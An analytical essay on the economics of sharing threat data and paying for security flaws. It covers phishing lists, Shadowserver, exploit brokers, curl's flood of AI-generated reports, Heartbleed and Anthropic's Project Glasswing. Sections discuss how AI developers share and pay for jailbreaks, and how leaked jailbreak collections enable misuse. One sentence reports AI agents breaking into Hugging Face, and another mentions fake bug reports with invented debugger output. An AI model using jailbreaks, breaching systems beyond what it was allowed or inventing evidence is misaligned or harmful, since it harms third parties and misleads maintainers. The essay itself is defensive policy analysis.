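Under VirusTotal's rule, a firm without a scanner can't get the verdicts, whereas in this club a firm that is bad at finding phishing sites can stay in by paying. The fee also answers much of Olson's objection, because a firm that invests in finding sites would earn money from its competitors. But it gives members a reason to cheat by claiming that they had found an address before seeing it on the shared list, so Moore and Clayton suggested planting a few fake addresses to catch cheats. One reader pointed out that a dishonest firm could even create phishing sites to "find" them. Another, from the take-down firm PhishLabs, wrote that many firms got their data from internet providers under contracts that forbade them to pass it on. Moore later told Harvard Magazine that he had tried and failed to persuade the firms to share.

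### Shadowserver loses its sponsor

The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit, gives its data to everyone free of charge. It looks for infected and vulnerable machines across the internet and reports them to the organisations responsible. According to the foundation's *Thanking our supporters*, these organisations include internet providers, hospitals, schools and 201 national computer security teams in 175 countries and territories.

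Charging for Shadowserver's reports would defeat much of their purpose. Spamhaus can charge large mail providers because a blocklist protects the provider's own users. A Shadowserver report often protects strangers from the recipient's infected machines, and the network owners who care least about protecting strangers would be the first to stop paying.

The network equipment maker Cisco was Shadowserver's main funder for more than 15 years, until it withdrew in early 2020. MyBroadband's *The Internet needs your help* reported that Shadowserver lost seven Cisco-funded technical staff and had to move 1,340 servers out of Cisco's data centre by 26 May. According to IPS News' *Shadowserver, an Internet Guardian, Finds a Lifeline*, it needed hundreds of thousands of dollars for the move and another $1.7m to get through the year. Cisco did not explain its decision to Krebs on Security (2020), but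 said it supported turning Shadowserver into an industry alliance with many contributors.

Because of the pandemic, Cisco extended the deadline to 31 August. By then the security company Trend Micro had promised $600,000 over three years, and the Internet Society, a non-profit, had given $400,000. Avast gave $500,000 in September, the largest single donation of the year according to *Avast supports The Shadowserver Foundation's mission to make the internet more secure* (Baloo, 2020). If Trend Micro paid in equal yearly instalments, the three donors provided $1.1m in 2020, so the foundation still needed many smaller donors. Shadowserver also lets organisations request a "voluntary invoice", which may suit a company that finds it easier to pay a bill than to make a gift.

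This is close to what Varian's total-effort model predicts, except that in the model the others start paying as soon as the main funder stops. In practice they had a few weeks to learn that the service was in danger, agree to help and transfer the money. Shadowserver might well have closed if the pandemic had not postponed the move.

### What AI developers tell each other

AI developers began to share threat data formally in March 2025, through the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum is a non-profit funded by the industry, with six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that the members may exchange:

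- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks
- threats, such as the people who try to break into or manipulate a model and the methods they use
- worrying capabilities, such as an ability to help with biological weapons or advanced cyberattacks

Before the agreement, the Forum mainly passed on news of what its members were publishing, such as several jailbreaks from Anthropic or OpenAI's reports on how people had misused its models. Under the agreement, members exchange unpublished material, including whole collections of jailbreaks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. They have also used the agreement to develop guidance and test sets for "dual-use" questions on biology and computer security, which both researchers and attackers might ask.

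The Forum reports that the shared information has led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms. It gives no figures for how many jailbreaks the members exchanged, how many also worked on another member's model, or how quickly anyone fixed them. Moore and Clayton could measure the harm from not sharing because they had both firms' lists, but no outsider has equivalent data on jailbreaks.

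The agreement is voluntary and mainly covers large-scale dangers such as weapons and advanced cyberattacks. It does not seem to cover ordinary fraud. If a developer closes the account of someone who writes romance scams, the scammer can open one with a competitor, and the agreement does not require anyone to warn that competitor.

Developers share more readily when they are the victims. *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced in April 2026 that they were using the Forum to exchange information on accounts that copy their models. The copiers, whom the three companies believe to be Chinese competitors, put huge numbers of questions to a model and train their own on the answers, a practice called adversarial distillation. Developers lose business to the copies, so each has a private reason to report the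 accounts. Reporting also helps the public, because a copy acquires the original's abilities without its safeguards, as the Forum's director told Congress in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026).

### Legal limits and government plans

Competition law makes developers cautious about sharing information, because rivals that discuss how strict their filters are could also agree not to make them stricter, or to all delay a product. The Frontier Model Forum therefore allows members to use what they receive only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety and security, according to its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). For example, members may use it to improve their safeguards, monitoring or red teaming, but not to make a more competitive model. The Forum also warns that companies will share less if sharing exposes them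 to lawsuits or obliges them to file an official report.

Meserole asked for clear guidance on what developers may tell each other under antitrust and export-control law. He also wanted to know when the government might have to publish what a company had told it in confidence.

In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allows companies to share signs of cyberattacks, and defences against them, with one another and with the government, and shields them from some lawsuits for doing so. It may cover some jailbreaks, but Congress wrote it with network intrusions in mind, not chatbots that give advice on weapons. After a series of short extensions, it is due to expire on 11 December 2026. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other businesses want it renewed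 until 2035. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long renewal include a provision on free speech, according to *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (Roll Call, 2026).

In July 2025 the Trump administration also proposed an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI. Banks, power companies and other industries already have ISACs, whose members warn each other of attacks, but the AI-ISAC would be the first not to belong to a particular industry, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The technology industry's ISAC responded with a post entitled *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, and Meserole likewise preferred improving existing channels to building new ones. In February 2026 an official at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said that talks were continuing and that he knew of no completion date, according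 to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

In July the White House announced a group in which AI developers and essential services such as hospitals and banks would share information about software vulnerabilities that AI finds, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). In October President Trump announced an AI task force that apparently did not include CISA, the agency with most of the government's experience of working with such companies. On 12 November the task force discussed how to get companies to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, and standards for how developers would report safety incidents, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), but it adopted no rule.

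These plans would mostly help hospitals, banks and power companies protect themselves. They would do less to help one developer learn about a jailbreak that another has found. Public funding can also disappear as suddenly as Cisco's did. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security suspended money that Congress had set aside for the ISAC for state and local governments, according to a letter published by Senate Democrats.

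### The developers outside the club

The Forum's six members include neither Chinese developers nor most of the companies whose models anyone can download. Nvidia leads a separate group of more than 30 companies, the Open Secure AI Alliance, which formed in July 2026 after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not in it (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance*). The Forum plans to try sharing with other leading developers, but in May 2026 it still described the exchange as a pilot among its own members.

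Any developer outside the exchange can undermine the protection it provides. If all six members block a universal jailbreak but a seventh developer with a similarly capable model never hears of it, misusers can switch to that model.

### When the contribution is also an attack

VirusTotal's rule might seem a natural way to expand the group of AI developers that share threat data. Only developers that contribute jailbreaks would receive everyone else's. Like jailbreaks, malware samples are dangerous, and antivirus firms have exchanged them for decades.

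Criminals already have most of the malware on VirusTotal, and antivirus firms can send out a signature quickly. By contrast, a jailbreak found by a developer's own red team may be unknown to any attacker. With small changes, it may also work on several competitors' models, and each competitor needs time to repair its safeguards and check for new false refusals. Until they have all finished, anyone who obtains the shared collection can use the jailbreak on the models still unrepaired.

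Each new member makes a leak more likely. To use invented figures, suppose every member has a 1% chance of leaking the collection in a given year. Six members then have a 6% chance between them, and 30 members have a 26% chance. Suppose also that a leak would cause $100m of harm, and that a newcomer would use the collection to prevent $2m of misuse a year on its own model. Admitting the newcomer is worthwhile if its chance of leaking is 1%, which adds $1m a year in expected harm, but not if the chance is 3%, which adds $3m. The number of jailbreaks a newcomer has found is a poor guide to whether it can keep a secret. Under a contribution rule, even a criminal group with a front company could trade one good jailbreak for hundreds.

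The rule would also exclude the wrong developers. Excluding a small developer that has no red team would leave its safeguards weak and third parties would suffer the harm, whereas the customers of a security firm that VirusTotal cut off could buy another product.

False contributions would also be a problem, as they were for antivirus firms. A member could submit thousands of trivial variations on one jailbreak to meet its quota. A malicious member could label harmless medical questions as jailbreaks, and any competitor that trained its filter on them without checking would start blocking doctors' questions. Shared lists of abusive accounts carry a similar danger. If six developers automatically copy each other's bans, one mistaken ban shuts an innocent person out of all their models.

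Some of these problems become easier if members don't have to hand over the attack itself. The finder could tell only the developers whose models are affected, and send the others a description after the repair. A trusted body could keep the collection, run it against any developer's model on request, and report what got through. Small developers would then learn how weak their safeguards are without receiving hundreds of working jailbreaks. The body would have to vet whoever asked, since a misuser could use the service to find out which model to attack. It would also do little for models people have already downloaded.

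Moore and Clayton's finder's fee would fit such an arrangement better than VirusTotal's rule does. Developers would earn money for the jailbreaks they find, and their access would depend on how well they keep secrets. But developers that find few jailbreaks would have to pay, and those with the weakest safeguards have little reason to join an arrangement that charges them.

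## Bounties and brokers: paying for each flaw found

Moore never persuaded the take-down firms to pay each other for phishing addresses, but software companies have paid outsiders to report vulnerabilities since the 1990s. Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* dates the first recognisable scheme to 1995, when Netscape invited researchers to look for flaws in a test version of its browser.

This kind of reward is called a bug bounty. The company pays only for flaws that turn out to be real, and it gets help from people it could not hire. But a flaw is also worth money to anyone who wants to break into computers, so the company may have to compete for it.

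### Who buys flaws

Software makers buy flaws in their own products to fix them. Google paid researchers a record $17.1m in 2025 and has paid more than $81m since 2010, according to TechRadar. Apple has paid over $35m to more than 800 researchers since 2020, an average of roughly $44,000 each.

Some security firms buy flaws in other companies' software to protect their own customers. The American firm iDefense began doing this in 2002. TippingPoint, which made devices that block attacks on a company's network, followed in 2005 with the Zero Day Initiative. When a researcher sends in a flaw, the Initiative's staff check it, pay for it and report it to the software's maker. While the maker prepares a fix, the firm writes a filter for its own devices, so its customers are protected first. Customers' subscriptions pay for the bounties, and everyone eventually gets the fix. Trend Micro bought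 TippingPoint for $300m in 2015, as Fortune (2016) reported. The Initiative has paid out tens of millions of dollars over two decades, according to *Edge Under Siege*, a report by TrendAI, Trend Micro's business arm.

An exploit broker buys working attacks on software flaws that the maker does not know about, then resells the attacks, mostly to governments. Zerodium, founded in 2015, made this trade public by publishing its prices. According to ForkLog, it refined the exploits it bought, then sold them to a few clients, mainly intelligence and police agencies in NATO countries. The maker never learns of the flaw, so everyone who uses the software remains exposed.

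### Why brokers can pay more

The table compares makers' top awards with prizes at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest run by the Zero Day Initiative, and with offers from Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates. TrendAI compiled the figures for the contest prizes and the broker's offers. The figures for Google's awards come from TechRadar and SecurityWeek.

| Complete break-in to | Maker's top award | Contest prize | Crowdfense's offer |
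|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone, without any action by the user | $2m (over $5m with bonuses) | $250,000 | $5m to $7m |
| Android phone, without any action by the user | $1.5m | $250,000 | $5m |
| Chrome on a desktop computer | $250,000 (plus a possible bonus of the same size) | $85,000 to $200,000 | $1.5m |
| Home router | varies | $3,000 to $25,000 | $50,000 |

The categories don't match exactly, and the broker's figures are what it offers, not necessarily what it pays. Other brokers advertise even more. In 2023 the Russian broker Operation Zero offered up to $20m for an attack on a phone. Its chief executive said competitors were probably also paying more than their publicly listed prices, SecurityWeek reported.

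Makers have raised their bounties without closing the gap with brokers. Apple's first bounty program, announced in 2016, offered up to $200,000, and the broker Exodus soon offered up to $500,000 for an attack on the iPhone. Apple's top award before bonuses is now 10 times as high, but Crowdfense's offer is 10 to 14 times what Exodus offered.

One reason is that the maker bears little of the harm. Apple says the most sophisticated attacks on iPhones come from commercial spyware and affect very few people. Those people may be journalists or opposition politicians, and an attack can do them great damage, but Apple will not lose many customers over it. A government that wants to read a particular person's messages may have no cheaper way to do so.

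The maker also has to buy far more flaws than an attacker does. Suppose a phone has 50 flaws, any one of which would let a spy agency break in, and access is worth $5m to the agency. To outbid the agency for all of them, the maker would have to pay over $5m each, or more than $250m in total. If the phone had only three such flaws, the maker could buy them all for a little over $15m. Outbidding attackers is therefore much more realistic when few flaws are left.

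Makers still receive many reports because sellers care about more than price. A broker wants a reliable, finished attack, which takes much more work than showing that a flaw exists. Brokers often pay in instalments and stop paying if the maker fixes the flaw. TrendAI points out that researchers who sell to the Zero Day Initiative get public credit and know that nobody will use their work for spying.

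High broker prices are partly good news for defenders. Prices have risen because phones have become harder to break into, according to Red Hot Cyber, and an attack that costs millions is too expensive to use on ordinary people. ForkLog adds that Apple and Google now release fixes faster, so the flaws a broker holds lose their value sooner. The broker's clients then have to buy replacements more often, just as defenders have to renew their defences.

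A seller may also deal with both sides. In 2022 Sophos, a security firm, paid a pseudonymous researcher $20,000 for a flaw in one of its products, then discovered that attackers had been using it before the report arrived. The researcher claimed to be in Japan, but the device's network address was in China. Sophos doesn't have enough evidence to connect the researcher with the attacks. Still, an attacker who expects to lose an exploit soon could profit from it one last time by selling it to the maker.

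### Bounties against salaries

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) compared paying bounties with hiring more security staff for the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Over about three years, Google had paid roughly $580,000 in 501 rewards for Chrome, and Mozilla about $570,000 in 190 rewards for Firefox, according to iTnews' *Study finds bug bounties an economic incentive*. The average was about $1,160 per flaw in Chrome and $3,000 per flaw in Firefox.

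Finifter and colleagues concluded that bounties were between 2 and 100 times as cost-effective as hiring security staff. Network Computing reported from their study that Chrome's bounty cost $485 a day and Firefox's $658, compared with about $500 a day for one member of a browser's security team. One employee would have had to find about three flaws a week for three years to match Chrome's outside researchers.

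The comparison makes bounties look cheaper than they are, because it leaves out the cost of reading reports. Since December 2017, Sophos has received 7,091 reports and paid a total of $599,695 for 1,343 of them. If its staff spent two hours on each rejected report at $60 an hour, those reports cost about $690,000, more than the rewards.

Bounties are also cheap because the people who find nothing work for free. If 20 researchers each spend a week looking and one of them earns $3,000, the company has bought 20 weeks of searching for $150 a week. This works as long as enough people are willing to search without guaranteed pay.

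### Do flaws run out?

A company could eventually stop paying for flaws if its software ran out of them. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2004), the security researcher Eric Rescorla doubted that searching noticeably reduced the number left. He also argued that searching can do harm, because when a maker publishes a fix, attackers learn about the flaw and can use it against anyone slow to install the fix. The search is worthwhile only if attackers might otherwise have found the same flaw, which may be unlikely in a program with thousands of them.

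Suppose that publishing a fix leads to $1m of harm to people who install it late, while an attacker who secretly found the flaw would do $10m of harm. Finding and fixing the flaw is then worthwhile only if the chance that an attacker would have found it is above 10%.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation estimated how often this happens, using data on more than 200 exploits that a private group had kept secret. The exploits remained usable for an average of 6.9 years, and in a typical year outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws behind them. At that rate, the chance that outsiders will have disclosed a given flaw passes 10% after about two years, so fixing a flaw in software that people will use for a decade is usually worthwhile, though the benefit may come slowly.

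There is also some evidence that the supply of flaws falls over time. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter studied 7.5 years of OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers are unusually careful about security. When the study began, 61% of the code in the latest version was already there in the same form, as were 62% of the reported vulnerabilities. Reports of these old flaws became significantly less frequent. But in a note to his earlier paper, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment warned that the decline had started later and was slower than he first estimated. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the record to 22 years of OpenBSD and added nine years of Firefox. Both became more secure, although developers were not necessarily writing safer code.

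New code keeps adding flaws, which limits how far bounty spending can fall. A study of flaw lifetimes in open-source software, quoted by Dana (2024) in a mailing-list discussion, found no evidence that developers were introducing significantly fewer flaws over time. Suppose a program contains 1,000 flaws, developers add 50 a year, and researchers find 5% of the total each year. They find 50 a year, so the total stays the same. If better tools raise the share to 30%, researchers find 300 in the first year and about 110 in the fifth, but the number eventually returns to 50, because in the long run they can find only as many flaws as developers add. By then the program is much safer, with about 170 flaws instead of 1,000, but the company still pays for 50 discoveries a year.

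The AI-assisted searches of 2026 look like the start of such a surge. Besides the 271 flaws in Firefox, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) lists 127 that Google fixed in Chrome that spring, up from 30, and at least 52 that Apple fixed, up from 20. Curl fixed 188 vulnerabilities in its first 29 years, to the end of April 2026, and 49 more in its next three releases, the last of them in October.

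Stenberg (2026), in *Approaching zero bugs?*, proposed a test of whether the supply of undiscovered flaws was running out. If tools had found nearly all the old flaws, new reports would mostly concern recent code, so the average age of reported flaws would fall. By April the average age had not begun to fall in curl, and he concluded that "we are not close". His data covered only one project, and the surge had barely started. In his October slides he thought the surge would probably slow eventually, and that new findings tended to be less serious.

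AI also weakens Rescorla's objection. People who run similar tools on the same code find the same flaws, and Stenberg reports frequent duplicates. If attackers can run those tools too, their chance of finding any given flaw is probably well above 5.7% a year. Finding and fixing that flaw first is then worthwhile even if thousands of others remain.

### Curl: from false reports to too many real ones

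Curl's bounty opened in April 2019. It paid $500 for a low-severity flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one, according to Brockmeier (2026) in *Open source security in spite of AI*. The money came from the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that software companies pay into. In *The pressure* and earlier posts, Stenberg counts 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in rewards, or about $1,150 per flaw. For most of that time, more than 15% of reports described a real vulnerability.

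In 2025 the share of reports that described a real flaw fell below 5%. Curl's maintainers had been reading six or seven reports for each real flaw and now had to read more than 20. AI tools had made it easy to write a convincing report without finding a flaw. One report in May 2025 included detailed debugger output, but both the output and the faulty function it described were invented. In the talk that Brockmeier reported on, Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on that report.

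He tried several remedies before giving up on the bounty. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. He also published their reports to shame them, which helped a little.

People also suggested charging a small fee for each report, which in theory would discourage the worst ones. A report with a 1% chance of earning $500 is worth $5 to its sender, so a $10 fee would make it unprofitable. A report with a 15% chance is worth $75 and would still be worth sending. Stenberg objected that collecting fees from around the world would create more work, and that some people with real findings would not pay.

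Curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. The number of reports fell in February and rose again in March, but now the reports were good. By late April they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities. In one week in October, curl received about ten reports a day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*.

It is hard to tell how much ending the bounty contributed to this, because the AI tools improved at about the same time. Google's experience suggests that money still attracts false reports. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that Google was still paying bounties in October 2026, when it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source program because invalid AI-generated ones had overwhelmed its reviewers. But money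 can't be the whole explanation, because other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, saw little or no increase during curl's worst year.

The good reports were in some ways a bigger burden, because the maintainers could not dismiss them quickly. They had to reproduce each problem, judge how serious it was, find out when it had entered the code, write a fix and publish an explanation. In May Stenberg was working more than he ever had, and his wife was worried about his hours. Stenberg (2026) explained in *ignore the slop* that the project could not ignore reports that came from AI, because the flaws were real and some of the maintainers sell support to customers who expect secure software.

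Curl no longer had a bounty to cut and had little money to hire anyone. Stenberg asked companies that use curl to buy support contracts. The maintainers then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July, while continuing to support paying customers. Stenberg reported that no other users signed up in response, and concluded that commercial users were not worried. They may also have expected the maintainers to return in August and fix everything for free, which is what happened.

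In October curl made reports of low- and medium-severity flaws public so that more people could help with them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepted that this gives attackers more time to use a flaw before the fix is out. He had considered ignoring the least serious flaws, but if curl refuses to give a real flaw an entry in CVE, the public numbering system for known vulnerabilities, someone else can assign one on appeal.

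Anthropic's free scanning service added to the queue in November. Two weeks later, 11 of the bugs it had reported were still unfixed, and Stenberg wrote that curl might leave the service if its findings remained so trivial.

His October slides quote an example from Contrast Security, a security firm, that shows where the cost now lies. An AI scan of a company's program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would cost $128,000, or about 400 times as much as the scan, before anyone had fixed anything. (Contrast Security sells tools for finding and ranking flaws, so it has an interest in the example.)

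### The Internet Bug Bounty's 80/20 split

The Internet Bug Bounty had also tried to pay for repairs. It gave 80% of each reward to the person who found the flaw and 20% to the open-source project that fixed it. It paid only after the project published the fix, so nobody could be paid for an invented flaw.

Whether the split is fair depends on how long each job takes. Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours finding a flaw, a maintainer spends five hours fixing it, and the reward is $1,000. The researcher gets $800 and the project $200, so both earn $40 an hour. If AI cuts the search to one hour, the researcher earns $800 an hour and the maintainer still earns $40. The fund then mostly pays people to add to the maintainer's queue. It also pays the maintainer nothing for reading reports that turn out to be wrong.

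The Internet Bug Bounty fund stopped accepting submissions on 27 March 2026. HackerOne (2026), the company that runs it, said AI had shifted the balance between finding flaws and the capacity to fix them, and that it was considering new incentives. The fund had paid out more than $1.5m since 2012, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Node.js, a widely used system for running web applications, had depended on the fund since 2016 and paused its own bounty when it lost that money, according to Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

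Reversing the split would give the project $800 of each $1,000, but a maintainer with no spare time can't fix flaws faster for more money. Steady funding for maintainers may be a better way to pay for repairs than a payment for each flaw, because it lets a project hire someone.

### Lower prices for what AI can find

Companies with larger budgets have kept their bounties but changed what they pay for. SecurityWeek reported that in 2026 Google cut some Chrome rewards to a tenth of their previous size, while offering its highest awards for attacks that AI can't easily produce. Google still expected to pay more in total than in 2025. Mozilla no longer pays for Firefox flaws that its internal tools have already found, according to its *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026).

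GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, cut its public rewards by at least half in July, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). A critical flaw now earns $10,000 instead of $20,000 to $30,000 or more, but researchers whom GitHub invites into a permanent group can earn at least $30,000 for a critical flaw.

These cuts make sense if the company runs the same tools itself. Paying an outsider $5,000 for a flaw that a $300 scan would find wastes money, and the reward encourages many people to report the same flaw. The cuts are riskier for a company that doesn't scan its own code, because attackers can run the tools too. Invited groups reduce false reports but make it harder for talented newcomers to get started.

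### What developers pay for jailbreaks

AI developers have adopted bounties for jailbreaks, on narrower terms. In May 2025 Anthropic offered invited testers up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that got past a new version of its filters on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In July 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single jailbreak that made its ChatGPT agent answer all ten of its test questions on biology and chemistry, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers using several jailbreaks. OpenAI vetted applicants and required them to sign a secrecy agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and anything they found.

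As with software, the developer buys a lot of searching for each dollar. In an earlier Anthropic programme with a top reward of $15,000, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a prototype of the filters, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. If one of them had won the top reward on the last day, Anthropic would have paid $5 per hour of the group's work. However, the prototype refused too many harmless questions to be usable in practice. When Anthropic opened a more practical version to the public for a week in February 2025, four people got through every level of the test, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and they shared $55,000.

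Apple's top award is 80 times as large as a $25,000 reward. A fraudster who could reuse a universal jailbreak for months might well earn more than $25,000 from it, so the reward probably won't persuade someone who already has criminal customers to report the jailbreak instead. It may be enough for a researcher who would never sell to criminals. The developer has the same reason as Apple not to offer more, since most of the harm would fall on other people.

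Secrecy agreements keep a working jailbreak from spreading while the developer repairs its safeguards. They can also stop the finder from warning other developers whose models have the same weakness, unless the agreement makes an exception. Customers and the public seldom learn how many people tried to break the safeguards or how many succeeded, though they would need both numbers to judge them.

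### Why a jailbreak is harder to buy than a bug

When OpenAI opened its general bug bounty in 2023, it excluded jailbreaks, arguing that problems with a model's behaviour are not separate bugs that can be fixed directly. A typical software flaw is a mistake in particular lines of code, which the maintainer can correct and then test against the attack. A jailbreak usually can't be traced to particular lines. The developer can train the model or its filter on examples of the jailbreak, but a variation may still work, and a broader fix may block honest users. But Rescorla's worry about people who are slow to install fixes applies mainly to models that users have downloaded.

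Reports of jailbreaks are also harder to check than reports of software flaws. Apple builds hidden markers called Target Flags into its systems. A researcher who captures one has proved how far the attack got, so Apple can confirm the reward almost automatically. No marker can show that a model has given dangerous help. An expert has to judge whether the answer is correct and detailed enough to be useful, and whether the person could have found it in a textbook. A model's answers also vary from one attempt to the next. A jailbreak that works 30% of the time will usually fail if tested once, but a misuser who tries it ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

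A developer that pays for jailbreaks has to decide what counts as one jailbreak. Two reports of the same software flaw point to the same code, so a company can pay whoever reported it first, but two jailbreaks may share an idea and no wording. If the developer pays for each version, people will send in hundreds of small variations. If it pays only for new ideas, it has to decide which ideas are new, and researchers will dispute its decisions. Paying only for the first universal jailbreak avoids most of these disputes, but then a jailbreak that works on just one very dangerous question earns nothing, and researchers have little reason to keep looking once somebody has won.

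Without a reliable count, nobody can repeat Ozment and Schechter's test on jailbreaks. A developer could instead record how many hours skilled testers need to find a universal jailbreak and see whether the number rises. Those hours would still be hard to compare over time, because testers get better tools and the developer keeps changing the system. OpenBSD's old flaws became rarer partly because most of its code stayed the same for years. A developer that replaces its model every few months may keep its filters and its collection of known jailbreaks, but it has to pay people to search the new model again.

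## Paying for repairs and shared records: grants, coalitions and public budgets

A bounty rewards the person who finds a flaw, but someone else usually has to repair it. In open-source software, which anyone can use and change for free, that person is the project's maintainer, who is often unpaid. The repair protects every user, including those who have never contributed to the project.

Suppose 100,000 companies use a free library, and a flaw in it costs each of them an expected $50. A maintainer charging $100 an hour could repair it in ten hours for $1,000, saving the users $5m in total. But no company with only $50 at stake will pay $1,000 for the repair. If one of the users were a large bank with $20,000 at stake, it would gain from paying for the whole repair, as the party with the most to gain does in Varian's total-effort case. But the bank may not know that it uses the library, because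 free components often depend on other free components that nobody at the bank chose. Or it may patch only its own copy, which leaves everyone else exposed.

AI has made flaws easy to find, and other projects besides curl get more reports than their maintainers can handle. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) estimated that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week, while some now get hundreds at once, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026).

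Like the Internet Bug Bounty, huntr has paid for repairs as well as discoveries, rewarding both the person who reports a flaw and the maintainer who fixes it (*Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software*, 2025). These rewards don't give maintainers more time, so other donors have paid for staff and shared organisations instead.

### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free library that websites use to encrypt their traffic, so that nobody can intercept a password or card number. On 7 April 2014 its developers announced a flaw, soon known as Heartbleed, that had been in released versions for two years. To check that a connection was still open, a computer could send a server a short message and state its length, and the server would send the message back. OpenSSL did not compare the stated length with the real one, so an attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes,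 and receive nearly 64 kilobytes of the adjacent contents of the server's memory, which might include passwords or the site's secret key.

The repair took a few lines of code. About half a million websites had been vulnerable, and many belonged to companies that could easily have paid someone to look for such mistakes.

Before Heartbleed, the foundation behind OpenSSL received about $2,000 a year in donations. It also earned money from contracts for work such as adding features or helping customers with government certification, but its total income had never reached $1m a year. Only one developer worked on OpenSSL full time. No customer had much reason to pay for a search for old mistakes in the code, since everyone would share the benefit.

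In the week after the announcement, people donated about $9,000. Steve Marquess, who handled the foundation's money, wrote that OpenSSL needed at least half a dozen full-time developers. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, soon set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative, to which more than a dozen technology companies each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years. The initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and a review of the code.

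Earlier funding might not have prevented Heartbleed, because an experienced OpenSSL developer had reviewed the faulty code and missed the mistake. But one person reviewing everything is more likely to miss something than a team of six.

Companies gave again after the next crisis. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used library that volunteers maintained. By then OpenSSF had replaced the Core Infrastructure Initiative. The following May it presented a ten-point plan that would cost about $150m over two years, and companies pledged about $30m.

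OpenSSL's team said in August 2026 that its security inbox had gone from about nine messages a month to roughly 70, according to *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026). Poireault counted at least five new industry projects, announced within about two months, to deal with the increase in reports.

### Project Glasswing's credits

When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, it promised up to $100m in credits for using its models but gave only $4m in cash. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), $2.5m of the cash went to OpenSSF and Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation fund that pays for open-source security, and $1.5m went to the Apache Software Foundation.

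The credits went to large companies such as Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, which could have paid for their own scans, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the first 50 or so (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In August it announced another $35m, again entirely in credits, for groups that help open-source maintainers (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

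Credits usually cost the giver less than their face value. If running the model costs Anthropic 40% of the list price (an invented figure), $100m in credits costs it $40m. Credits can pay for finding a flaw and drafting a repair, but not for a maintainer's time to check, test and release it.

Anthropic also scans open-source software itself, and its models find possible vulnerabilities faster than people review and repair them. By 2 November 2026 the models had flagged 37,966, according to its dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports and, to Anthropic's knowledge, had repaired 629 of the reported flaws, or 12%.

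In May the same dashboard had shown 1,596 reports and 97 repairs (6%), according to a mailing-list post at Openwall (2026). Maintainers were therefore repairing flaws faster than before, but the number of reported but unrepaired flaws had roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a firm that sells data on vulnerabilities, counted only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger of findings, and 4,866 that maintainers had received but not fixed (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). His total of 5,083 nearly matches Anthropic's 5,087, so the two mainly disagree about how many are fixed. Anthropic keeps the details of each finding private until its disclosure period ends, so the ledger may still list some fixed flaws as merely reported. Even by Anthropic's count, seven out of eight flaws remain unfixed.

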